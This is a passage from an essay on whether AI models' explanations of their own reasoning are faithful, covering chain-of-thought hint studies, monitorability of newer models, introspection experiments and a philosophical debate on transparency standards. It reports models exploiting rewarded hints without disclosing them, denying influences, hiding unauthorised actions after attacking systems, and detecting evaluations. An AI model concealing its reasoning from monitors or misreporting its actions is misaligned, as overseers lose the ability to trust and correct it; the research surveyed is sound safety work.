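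A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team's main aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into readable components and describing how they interact. The team now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misbehaviour that does not show up in what they write and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research, including descriptions of what models do at levels above individual components.

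Lindsey's reasons concern what newer models do and how soon developers need answers. He does not say that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens in the activations, people who read only the text will miss more of it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and developers have to explain to the public why.

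Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding is falling behind. The Mythos and Astra findings fit that warning, since they concern models that became harder to follow as they became more capable. Cammarata's essay suggests the opposite, and some people at OpenAI greeted it as a historic breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance that makes some tasks easier, but sees no sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Understanding can fall further behind even as tools improve, because the gap also depends on how fast the models change.

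Single answers are just as important under the new priorities. When Anthropic investigates an incident, Lindsey writes, the result often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way. The investigators can ignore most of the network, but they need to find the few steps that led to the action. The published attribution graphs mostly explain how a model chose the next word after a sentence or two, but an agent may read and write many thousands of words before it breaks into a computer system.

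## Are a model's explanations of itself more accurate than a person's?

After an agent breaks into a computer system, investigators can start by reading the reasoning it wrote while it worked, or by asking it why it acted as it did. Both take much less work than tracing features in its activations, but an investigator who relies on a wrong explanation may repair the wrong thing.

### What a faithful explanation requires

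Suppose a user asks a chatbot a multiple-choice question about medicine and adds, "I think it's B, but I'm not sure." The chatbot answers B, and the user asks why. The explanation it then gives is faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was not faithful, because it described carrying the 1 when the model had used a different method.

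Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model can build on what it has written, much as a person doing long multiplication builds on the lines already on the page. A chain of thought is faithful if the answer depended on it and it doesn't leave out anything else that determined the answer, such as the user's guess.

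A researcher can also ask a model about its internal state, such as what it is thinking about. The answer is faithful only if it is true and the internal state caused it. If a bread feature is active but the model answers "bread" only because the word is common, the answer is a lucky guess.

The tests for all of these resemble Maier's experiment with the swinging cord. Researchers introduce a cause they control, check that it had an effect, and see whether the explanation mentions that cause.

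### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with a few worked examples and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. In one version, they arranged the options so that the right answer in every example was A. In another, the user suggested an answer.

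One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. When the examples were ordinary, the model reasoned that Rooney plays football and that the eighteen is the 18-yard box. When the answer to every example was A, and A stood for "implausible", the model reasoned that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf.

Such changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 sets of tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

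Those models had little special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that had more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others were suspicious, such as a note that gave the answer and implied that someone had obtained it without permission.

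The researchers counted only cases in which the hint moved the model to the hinted answer, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. If 100 answers moved to the hinted option, 10 of them by chance, and 20 chains of thought mentioned the hint, the mention rate would be 20 out of 90, or 22%. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

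When the researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet further, rewarding correct answers to difficult problems, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who read only the models' reasoning would probably not have noticed that they had learned to do this.

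Newer results are more favourable to chains of thought but less favourable to the answers users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 models with public weights. These models write their reasoning in a separate "thinking" text before the visible answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
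|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Models acknowledged the hint in their thinking text in almost 88% of cases, and in their answers in about a third. So the explanation a user receives can omit an influence that the model has already written down. These rates do not prove that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and hints were different, and the rates varied widely between models and types of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model denied that the question contained a hint, although the hint had influenced its answer.

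### Leaving something out and making something up

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. In the medical example, the user's guess might prompt the model to check option B first. If it then finds a good argument for B, and would have rejected B without one, the argument helped produce the answer. An explanation that gives the argument but leaves out the guess is then incomplete but still faithful.

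That may satisfy a user who wants to know whether to take the medicine, but someone checking whether the chatbot flatters its users needs to know about the guess. The hint tests measure what the checker needs to know, so their low rates are a serious result, but they don't show that the rest of the reasoning played no part in the answer.

Researchers have also tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning at all. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes how Lanham and colleagues compared the answers models gave with and without a chain of thought. If the answer stayed the same, they considered the reasoning post hoc, meaning it probably justified an answer the model would have given anyway. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then fell in larger models.

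The later paper's title summarizes its criticism that the measure may mostly reflect accuracy. A large model can answer an easy question correctly with or without written reasoning, so its answer rarely changes. Similarly, someone good at mental arithmetic will get 864 for 24 × 36 with or without paper. When she does use paper, her answer may still come from the lines she wrote, even though the test shows that she could have managed without them.

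### Models that write less of their reasoning down

As models improve, it matters more whether they could have done a task without their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the tests in which Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a second model, the monitor, can infer something about the first model's behaviour from its reasoning.

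In some of the tests, as in the hint studies, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of its output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

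Astra's average score across the tests was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the task and the chain of thought. Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter. It was more often empty or nearly empty, and it frequently lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of the same length.

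A gap remained between Astra's reasoning and what influenced its answers in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions and a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that change. Turpin and colleagues had found the same pattern in much weaker models.

On the health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. This is the reverse of what *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found, so neither the reasoning nor the answer consistently discloses more. Across the tests, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

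Astra may also have less need to write out its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from doing so, it could do far more tasks than earlier models could, including tasks that required it to answer immediately with a number. OpenAI adds that, according to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. Anthropic found the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

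None of this requires an intention to hide anything. Pupils who no longer need to write out their sums also leave less for the teacher to check. OpenAI says its findings are not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment, and that Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than Sol overall. But a developer who could once have found a mistake by reading the reasoning may now have no written reasoning to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

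*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of tests on Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored how strongly the internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. The judge found a connection to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

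Such readouts can pick up awareness that does not appear in the model's written output. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how or how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Even if a judge sees a connection in the readouts, that does not show what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

### Planting a thought

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has access to its own internal states, because a model can learn to talk about thoughts from people's writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Anthropic first published the experiments in 2025.

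To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. If the activations were (3, 1) for bread and averaged (1, 1) for other words, the pattern would be (2, 0). He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected a planted thought and what the thought was about.

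The model had to report the thought before writing anything related to it. Otherwise, it might have inferred the thought from its own repeated mentions of bread, as an observer could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. The model missed the pattern when it was too weak and gave confused replies when it was too strong. A 20% success rate is still far better than chance. A model that guessed would rarely have named the right concept and would also have raised false alarms, but Opus 4.1 almost never claimed to notice a thought when Lindsey had not planted one.

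Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies, in which people defended a choice they had not made. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, and inserted the unrelated word "bread" as its reply. When asked about the word, the model usually said it had been an accident. If Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

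The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suited the sentence. This is evidence that the model actually checks its own past states. The same experiment shows that the model can confidently give a false explanation when someone has altered those states.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, working with Lindsey, reproduced the basic effect in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The effect was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, rather than from the original training text.

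In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) extensively replicated the detection experiment in large models with public weights, but interpreted the results less favorably. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify what it was. When they named the wrong concept, it tended to be a common, concrete one such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect a planted concept than to name it correctly.

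On this account, a model can reliably detect a disturbance without identifying its source, so an investigator could take the detection seriously and still distrust the model's explanation. A LessWrong commenter on *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* goes further, objecting that detecting a signal from outside is not introspection at all. The objection has some force, because a planted pattern is an unusual disturbance, and a model that detects it might detect nothing about its ordinary reasoning. The objection is weaker against Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word, because in the trials without a planted pattern the model could draw only on its own earlier activations.

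Training can also improve these reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights to report briefly planted concepts. The model then correctly identified some concepts that had not been part of its training, such as "volcano". But this skill might not extend to reporting the causes of a refusal or a lie, so developers would have to test that separately.

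### The J-space

If a model can report some of its internal states, it may be because those states have a special role, like the one neuroscientists have proposed for conscious states in people. According to global neuronal workspace theory, specialised brain circuits do most of their work without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it becomes available to many of these circuits at once. She can then describe it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

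In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in a language model (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They looked for representations the model could put into words and found a set of them in a band of intermediate layers. They call this part of the activations the J-space.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted online, describes the main evidence. Once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. J-space patterns are weaker than other representations, but they affect the model's performance on some tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of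 simple facts mostly do not involve the J-space.

Blocking the J-space is the most informative of these tests because it separates abilities that usually occur together. But difficult tasks tend to fail first under any kind of damage, so the result is persuasive only to the extent that blocking other patterns of similar strength does less harm.

The J-space might explain why a model's self-explanations are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model could report accurately on what is in the J-space but have to guess about everything else. Similarly, in Ericsson and Simon's account, people can report what they are attending to but not processes they never attended to. This explanation would also fit the addition example if the two paths that produced 95 lie outside the J-space, although researchers found those paths in an older model using a different method.

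The experiments concern information that a model can report and use. Philosophers distinguish this from whether there is anything it is like to be the model, so the experiments do not show that Claude is conscious. That conclusion would also require that a workspace is enough for experience, which is disputed even for brains. Someone who accepts the workspace theory could still doubt that the J-space is similar enough to the brain's workspace.

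Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with Lindsey during the study, and Anthropic's team changed the study partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the experiments, but their commentary is not an independent replication.

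### Comparing the tests with those on people

Several of the tests on models have close counterparts among the experiments on people.

| What the researchers did | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced an influence and looked for it in the explanation | Almost no students mentioned the word pairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of hints, DeepSeek R1 39% |
| Presented a response as one's own when it was not | Participants noticed at most 26% of swapped photographs | Models usually disowned an inserted word, unless the matching concept had also been planted |
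| Asked how the answer was reached | 35 to 47% described their method entirely correctly | Claude 3.5 Haiku described school addition but used another method |

The models seem to do better in the first two rows, but the tests were not equally hard. The students had memorised the word pairs in an earlier task, whereas the model had the hint in the same prompt as the question and could draw on it at every step. A closer comparison would be a student who still had the list of word pairs in front of her. The inserted word was also obviously out of place, while a swapped photograph showed the other face from the pair.

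The percentages also have different denominators. About half of the students who answered "Tide" were probably right not to mention the word pairs, because they would have given that answer anyway. In the hint studies, researchers can ask the same model the same question without the hint, so they can leave out most of the answers that the hint did not change. This is an advantage of testing models, because nobody could ask the students about detergent again as if they had never seen the word pairs.

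Most of the experiments on people asked for reasons after the decision, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. A fairer comparison is with people who talk aloud while they work on a puzzle.

Most hint studies also have no equivalent of the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment, who tried to explain participants' decisions from their choices alone. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to language models in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own answers to imaginary situations, and a second model to predict the first model's answers. The first model predicted itself better, even though the second had learned from examples of the first model's behaviour. The advantage held only for simple tasks, so it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for people choosing a home.

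Brain surgery sometimes allows something close to planting a concept in a person, which has no everyday equivalent. For *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating one area gave patients a strong desire to move, and with more current they believed they had moved when they had not. Stimulating another area made them move without noticing.

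The patients did not recognise that the surgeon had caused the desire, whereas Lindsey's models sometimes identified a planted concept as planted. But Lindsey had told the models that he might plant one. Both experiments show that a sincere report can follow from an altered internal state, though they are too different for their success rates to be used to rank people and models.

Findings about people's explanations also stay useful for longer than findings about models' explanations. An employer can still learn something about the manager she hires today from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 findings, because people's brains have not changed much since then. Anthropic's hint study covers two models from 2025, and OpenAI found a substantial change between one flagship model and the next. A company that has checked how far it can rely on a model's explanations would have to check again after every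 update.

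## Is it a double standard to demand more transparency of machines than of people?

In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Judges don't have to meet the same test. They give reasons for a sentence but don't have to prove that those reasons caused it, even though psychologists have shown that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice.

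Some philosophers therefore see a double standard. Scott Hill, who disagrees with them, sets out their equal opacity argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency of them.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand more transparency of them.

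The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny either that AI systems do as well as people or that doing as well as people is good enough.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues gave an influential defence of the view that it is a double standard to demand more transparency of machines than of people in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think people should have some right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they object to requiring that explanation to describe the machine's inner workings, because human officials have never had to describe theirs.

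The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain a thing's behaviour. One can describe the physics of its parts, the design by which the parts work together, or the beliefs and desires that make sense of what it does. If Mary's friends want to know why she stayed at home on Saturday, it is enough to tell them that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete list of her brain states that evening would be true but useless to them.

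Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions call for the same kind of explanation as Mary's. A judge can say that a defendant's record counted for more than his youth, but nobody can see how her brain arrived at that balance. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn her view of whether a witness was believable. An algorithm can meet the same standard if a second program works out which facts mattered most to its decision. In an example they borrow from other researchers, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She can act on that explanation without knowing anything about the algorithm's weights.

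On this view, how transparent a decision must be depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Zerilli and colleagues consider several reasons for being stricter with algorithms anyway. One algorithm may affect millions of people, but so may one supreme court. Committee members have to justify their views to one another, but groups also accept poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. A parole board may expect better reasons than people in a queue do.

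They also think an algorithm does not need the threat of dismissal or prison that officials face for misbehaving, because it has no motives to lead it astray. This is harder to accept now that models have learned to exploit misleading hints when rewarded for it. Training can evidently push a system towards bad behaviour, whether or not one calls the result a motive.

Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. They think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little reason to use AI that was no better.

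### An inflated picture of people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics of neural networks compare them with an idealised human. He bases this warning on animal research, in which psychologists have tested children sitting on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas, without allowing for the difference. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds by human standards while exaggerating how well humans meet them.

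When researchers generate the picture that most strongly activates one unit of an image network, they often get strange creatures, such as "pig-snails". Researchers who used a similar technique on a neuron in a living monkey got equally strange pictures. It may therefore be a double standard to take such pictures as a sign that a network sees the world in an alien way.

Buckner also cites patients who have had their brain hemispheres surgically disconnected, often to treat seizures. Researchers can show only the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk. The patient gets up, but the left hemisphere, which mostly controls speech, has not received the instruction. When asked why he got up, he may say he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

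Buckner thinks critics confuse explaining what caused a decision with showing that it was right. He describes a program that played the video game *Frogger* and a second program that gave reasons for the first one's moves. The second program had learned from reasons people gave while playing, so its reasons were not directly connected to what caused the moves. People still found them more satisfying than more accurate reports.

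*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends Buckner's warning to language models. Researchers who are worried about treating a chatbot as a person can end up applying a stricter test to it than to people. The paper recommends settling such questions by experiment.

Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people, and says he is only considering whether the comparisons are fair. He does not draw the equal opacity argument's conclusion. His evidence supports the claim that people are opaque, but it does not settle what anyone should demand of machines.

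It also doesn't show that the two are equally opaque. Networks are easier to test, but people are sometimes better at describing how they decided. The people choosing a home, for example, described their decisions more accurately than Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it did addition. There is no obvious way to combine ease of testing and accuracy of self-description into a single score for transparency.

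### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill accepts that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but argues that this is not good enough. He is concerned with what the hidden part of a decision might contain. He considers human opacity stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe, whereas AI systems differ from one another, change quickly, and learn from very different data with very different goals.

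Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it has found a strange way of following its instructions. No human decision maker would do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. Hill does not claim that this will happen, but he argues that people who fear it gain nothing from learning that the AI can give plausible reasons, since those reasons could hide the danger.

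He makes the same point about discrimination. An employer can look for familiar kinds of prejudice in a hiring manager, for instance by checking how often she rejects applicants with foreign names. A network trained on her decisions might instead penalise a combination of postcode, school and employment gaps that nobody would think to check.

Hill denies that this is prejudice against machines. He would not entrust decisions to new kinds of human beings either, if they changed as fast as AI systems and might be as indifferent to other people's welfare.

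One weakness in his argument is that human opacity is neither very uniform nor very safe. Morris and colleagues found that people differed greatly in how well they knew their own decisions. People have also started wars and persecuted their neighbours while sincerely giving respectable reasons. Uniformity is not always an advantage either, because an appeal to another judge will not correct a prejudice that all judges share.

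A network with fixed weights can also be more stable than a person, and its owner can test it on a million cases before using it. A defender of equal standards could therefore say that Hill's argument justifies testing AI systems more, but not demanding that anyone understand them.

But testers can only try the cases they think of, and nobody thought to try Dean Pomerleau's network on a bridge. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. Looking inside a system is one way to find a danger before a situation triggers it. Hill's argument is therefore strongest for systems that act on their own in unfamiliar situations, including agents like those that have attacked real computer systems. It is weaker for a network with fixed weights that sorts the same kind of X-ray every day.

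### When the design matters

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, argue that a stricter standard for algorithms is justified in two kinds of situation. In one, an algorithm goes wrong because of its design. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle, and when the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down.

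In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This explains what the system did, but an engineer can't learn from it how to prevent the next crash. For that, she needs to know about the system's design, specifically that one faulty sensor was enough to produce the false "belief".

People's behaviour, too, sometimes has to be explained by how their brains work rather than by what they intend. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention patients with a neurological disorder that makes them shout obscenities. A desire to insult strangers would not explain the shouting. But engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, while scientists still know little about how the brain's wiring produces a particular intention. People also choose how to build an algorithm, so they bear more responsibility for its decisions than for those of another adult.

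Günther and Kasirzadeh start from a principle they think Zerilli and colleagues share, that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If more transparency is feasible for algorithms than for people, we should require more of algorithms under the same principle. Similarly, an accident investigator isn't being unfair to an airline when she asks for the flight recorder but not for a recording of the pilot's thoughts.

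Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this without giving up equal standards. Investigators of a serious accident also look beyond a pilot's stated reasons to her training, sleep and blood alcohol. The Boeing system also differs from a neural network because people designed its behaviour. They chose to rely on one sensor, so other engineers could find that choice and change it. A neural network's designers choose the training procedure and the data, but gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody may know which weights correspond to relying on one sensor.

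The other situation arises when beliefs and desires do not fit an algorithm at all. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image network with 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each for the colour of one pixel. A feature that helps it decide whether a picture contains a dog might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅.

Suppose an image classifier would have answered "dog" if pixel 2 had been blue. This fact does not correspond to any belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs, and in the next picture the colour of that pixel may make no difference. Dennett allows talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps predict what the system will do, which it would not do here. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such networks can be explained only in terms of their design.

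The imaginary formula may not be typical, since researchers have found features in models that people can name, such as the Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But circuit tracing explains only some of a model's answers, so many may still come from computations like that formula.

A network's design may not explain much either. As Creel pointed out, a reader could follow every multiplication in a network and still not know why it answered "dog". If neither reasons nor design can explain a decision, nobody can meet a stricter standard for machines by handing over documents, and the standard amounts to a demand for research or a ban on certain uses.

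### Reasons that commit a person

Uwe Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque. In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), he argues that people who give a reason both report a cause and commit themselves to acting on that reason in future. If a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by making their behaviour fit what they have said, an effect philosophers call mindshaping.

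Even confabulated reasons can influence people's later choices. Defenders of the equal opacity argument cite choice blindness as evidence that people do not know their own reasons. Peters points to later choice blindness experiments, in which people tended to stick with the choice they had been tricked into defending.

The AI explanations he had in mind came from a separate program. LIME, a well-known example, makes small changes to an opaque system's input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives similar outputs for inputs close to the original. It might report that a medical system diagnosed flu because the patient was sneezing and had a headache but no fatigue. The formula has no effect on the medical system, so a wrong explanation stays wrong until a person corrects it.

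Peters gives the example of a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. Suppose it classifies members of one ethnic group as high risk and everyone else as low risk, and that 90 of 100 prisoners are either young members of the group or older people outside it. An explanation program that gives youth as the reason for high-risk classifications will predict the system's decisions correctly for those 90 and wrongly for the other ten. It will make the same ten mistakes with 100 similar prisoners next year.

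A judge might also base a decision on a prisoner's ethnicity and sincerely say that she based it on age. Saying this gives her a reason to base later decisions on age. If she does so every time, her explanation will be right for the next 100 prisoners.

For the first 100, however, her explanation remains false. Peters acknowledges that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision. A prisoner who asked for an explanation, and whom she kept in jail because of his ethnicity, gains nothing from her later consistency. Mindshaping makes the reasons people give more useful for predicting what they will do than for finding out why they did something.

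It is also unclear how often people act consistently with the reasons they give. Peters infers that they usually do, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. But outsiders seldom see enough of an official's decisions to notice a pattern, and a manager can cite experience in one case and attitude in the next without openly contradicting herself. Peters notes that he knew of no study comparing how well people's explanations and AI explanations predict later decisions. He therefore claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, particularly where colleagues check one another, and accepts that AI could still be more transparent or more accurate overall.

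Peters adds that an expert's intuition can come from earlier explicit reasoning. A doctor may recognise an illness at once because she spent years working through such cases step by step, although she has since forgotten the steps. He finds her intuition less worrying than a correlation that a network found by itself. But he concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way. A network trained on diagnoses that doctors had carefully reasoned out also benefits indirectly from their reasoning, without having to follow it.

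His argument suggests that developers take a risk when they make a machine explain itself like a person. People trust someone who gives reasons partly because they expect her to stand by those reasons, so they may trust the machine because of a commitment it has not made.

### Machines that give their own reasons

Peters' point about separate explanation programs doesn't apply directly to language models, because the same model can produce both a decision and the reasons for it. Its chain of thought can influence the decision, and reasons it gives afterwards can influence the next one, because they remain in the text that the model processes. If the model writes that it rejected one job applicant for lack of experience, that sentence is part of its input when it assesses the next. An employer could test whether the sentence affects the second decision by changing "experience" to "qualifications"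 and running the model again.

A language model's stated reasons can affect its later decisions, but usually only within one conversation. An employer who uses a model to assess 1,000 applicants in separate conversations may get 1,000 unconnected explanations. By contrast, a manager's colleagues can remind her on Friday of the reasons she gave on Monday.

Developers could imitate this by storing a model's reasons and including them in later conversations, or by training the model to act on them. They would then have to check that the model hadn't just learned to repeat the reasons, because it could mention experience in every reply and still base its decisions on something else.

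This is also a problem for Zerilli and colleagues. In 2019, getting a neural network to give reasons like a person's was a technical problem. A chatbot can now write the kind of reasons a judge would give for almost any decision, including one it did not make. If an explanation only has to resemble the kind people give, nearly every chatbot will meet the standard.

Zerilli has since proposed a stricter test, in which a system's explanations must predict its decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. The test holds both to the same standard, but the evidence available for applying it differs. An auditor can check a model's reasons by rerunning it on altered applications, but to check a manager's reasons, she would have to search past decisions for similar applicants.

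### Why people ask more of algorithms

While the philosophers disagree about what people should demand, psychologists have studied what people do demand, and why. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suspected that people feel they understand human decision makers better than they do. In preliminary experiments with about 200 people each, reported in *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much a decision maker should have to explain itself. They demanded more explanation from an algorithm than from a judge (5.79 against 5.17), a recruiter (5.66 against 4.73) or a radiologist (5.77 against 5.43).

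The researchers then asked other participants how well they understood how a person or an algorithm made such decisions. The judge assessed the risk that a defendant would reoffend, the recruiter assessed video interviews, and the radiologist looked for disease in scans. Half the participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding. Psychologists often use this task because people who try to explain how something works tend to discover that they know less than they thought.

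| Decision maker | Understanding, rated at once | Understanding, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Explaining reduced the gap between judge and algorithm from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the gap between radiologist and algorithm from 1.52 to 0.33. A gap of 0.80 remained for recruiters. Many participants may have had job interviews themselves, so some of that gap could reflect real knowledge.

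These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the decisions, and nobody scored their explanations for accuracy. The task may also be too strict a test of how well people understand one another. Someone may be able to predict what will annoy a recruiter without being able to list the steps the recruiter follows to decide, just as a cyclist can balance without knowing the rule. Even so, participants' confidence fell much further for people than for algorithms, so apparently more of their confidence about people had been unfounded.

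Bonezzi and colleagues think the cause is projection, which means using one's own mind as a guide to someone else's. They tested this by telling some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it, to change how well participants thought they could do it themselves. Among those told that people are good at it, rated understanding of a judge fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the process, compared with 0.72 for an algorithm. Among those told that people are bad at it, the rating fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance.

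In another experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. Participants who didn't do this exercise lowered their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist by 1.06 points after giving an explanation. Those who did it lowered their ratings by 0.36 points, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. The exercise made no clear difference for the algorithm, which few people would have thought similar to themselves.

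The feeling of understanding also seems to affect trust. In a further experiment, participants imagined that they had failed a video screening for a job. Their average trust in the decision was 4.05 if a recruiter had made it and 2.88 if an algorithm had. Trust in the recruiter's decision was lower, at 3.63, among participants who had first written about how they differed from a recruiter. Statistically, the feeling of understanding accounted for a little over a third of the gap between recruiter and algorithm. Doubts about whether an algorithm can judge a person may have contributed to the rest.

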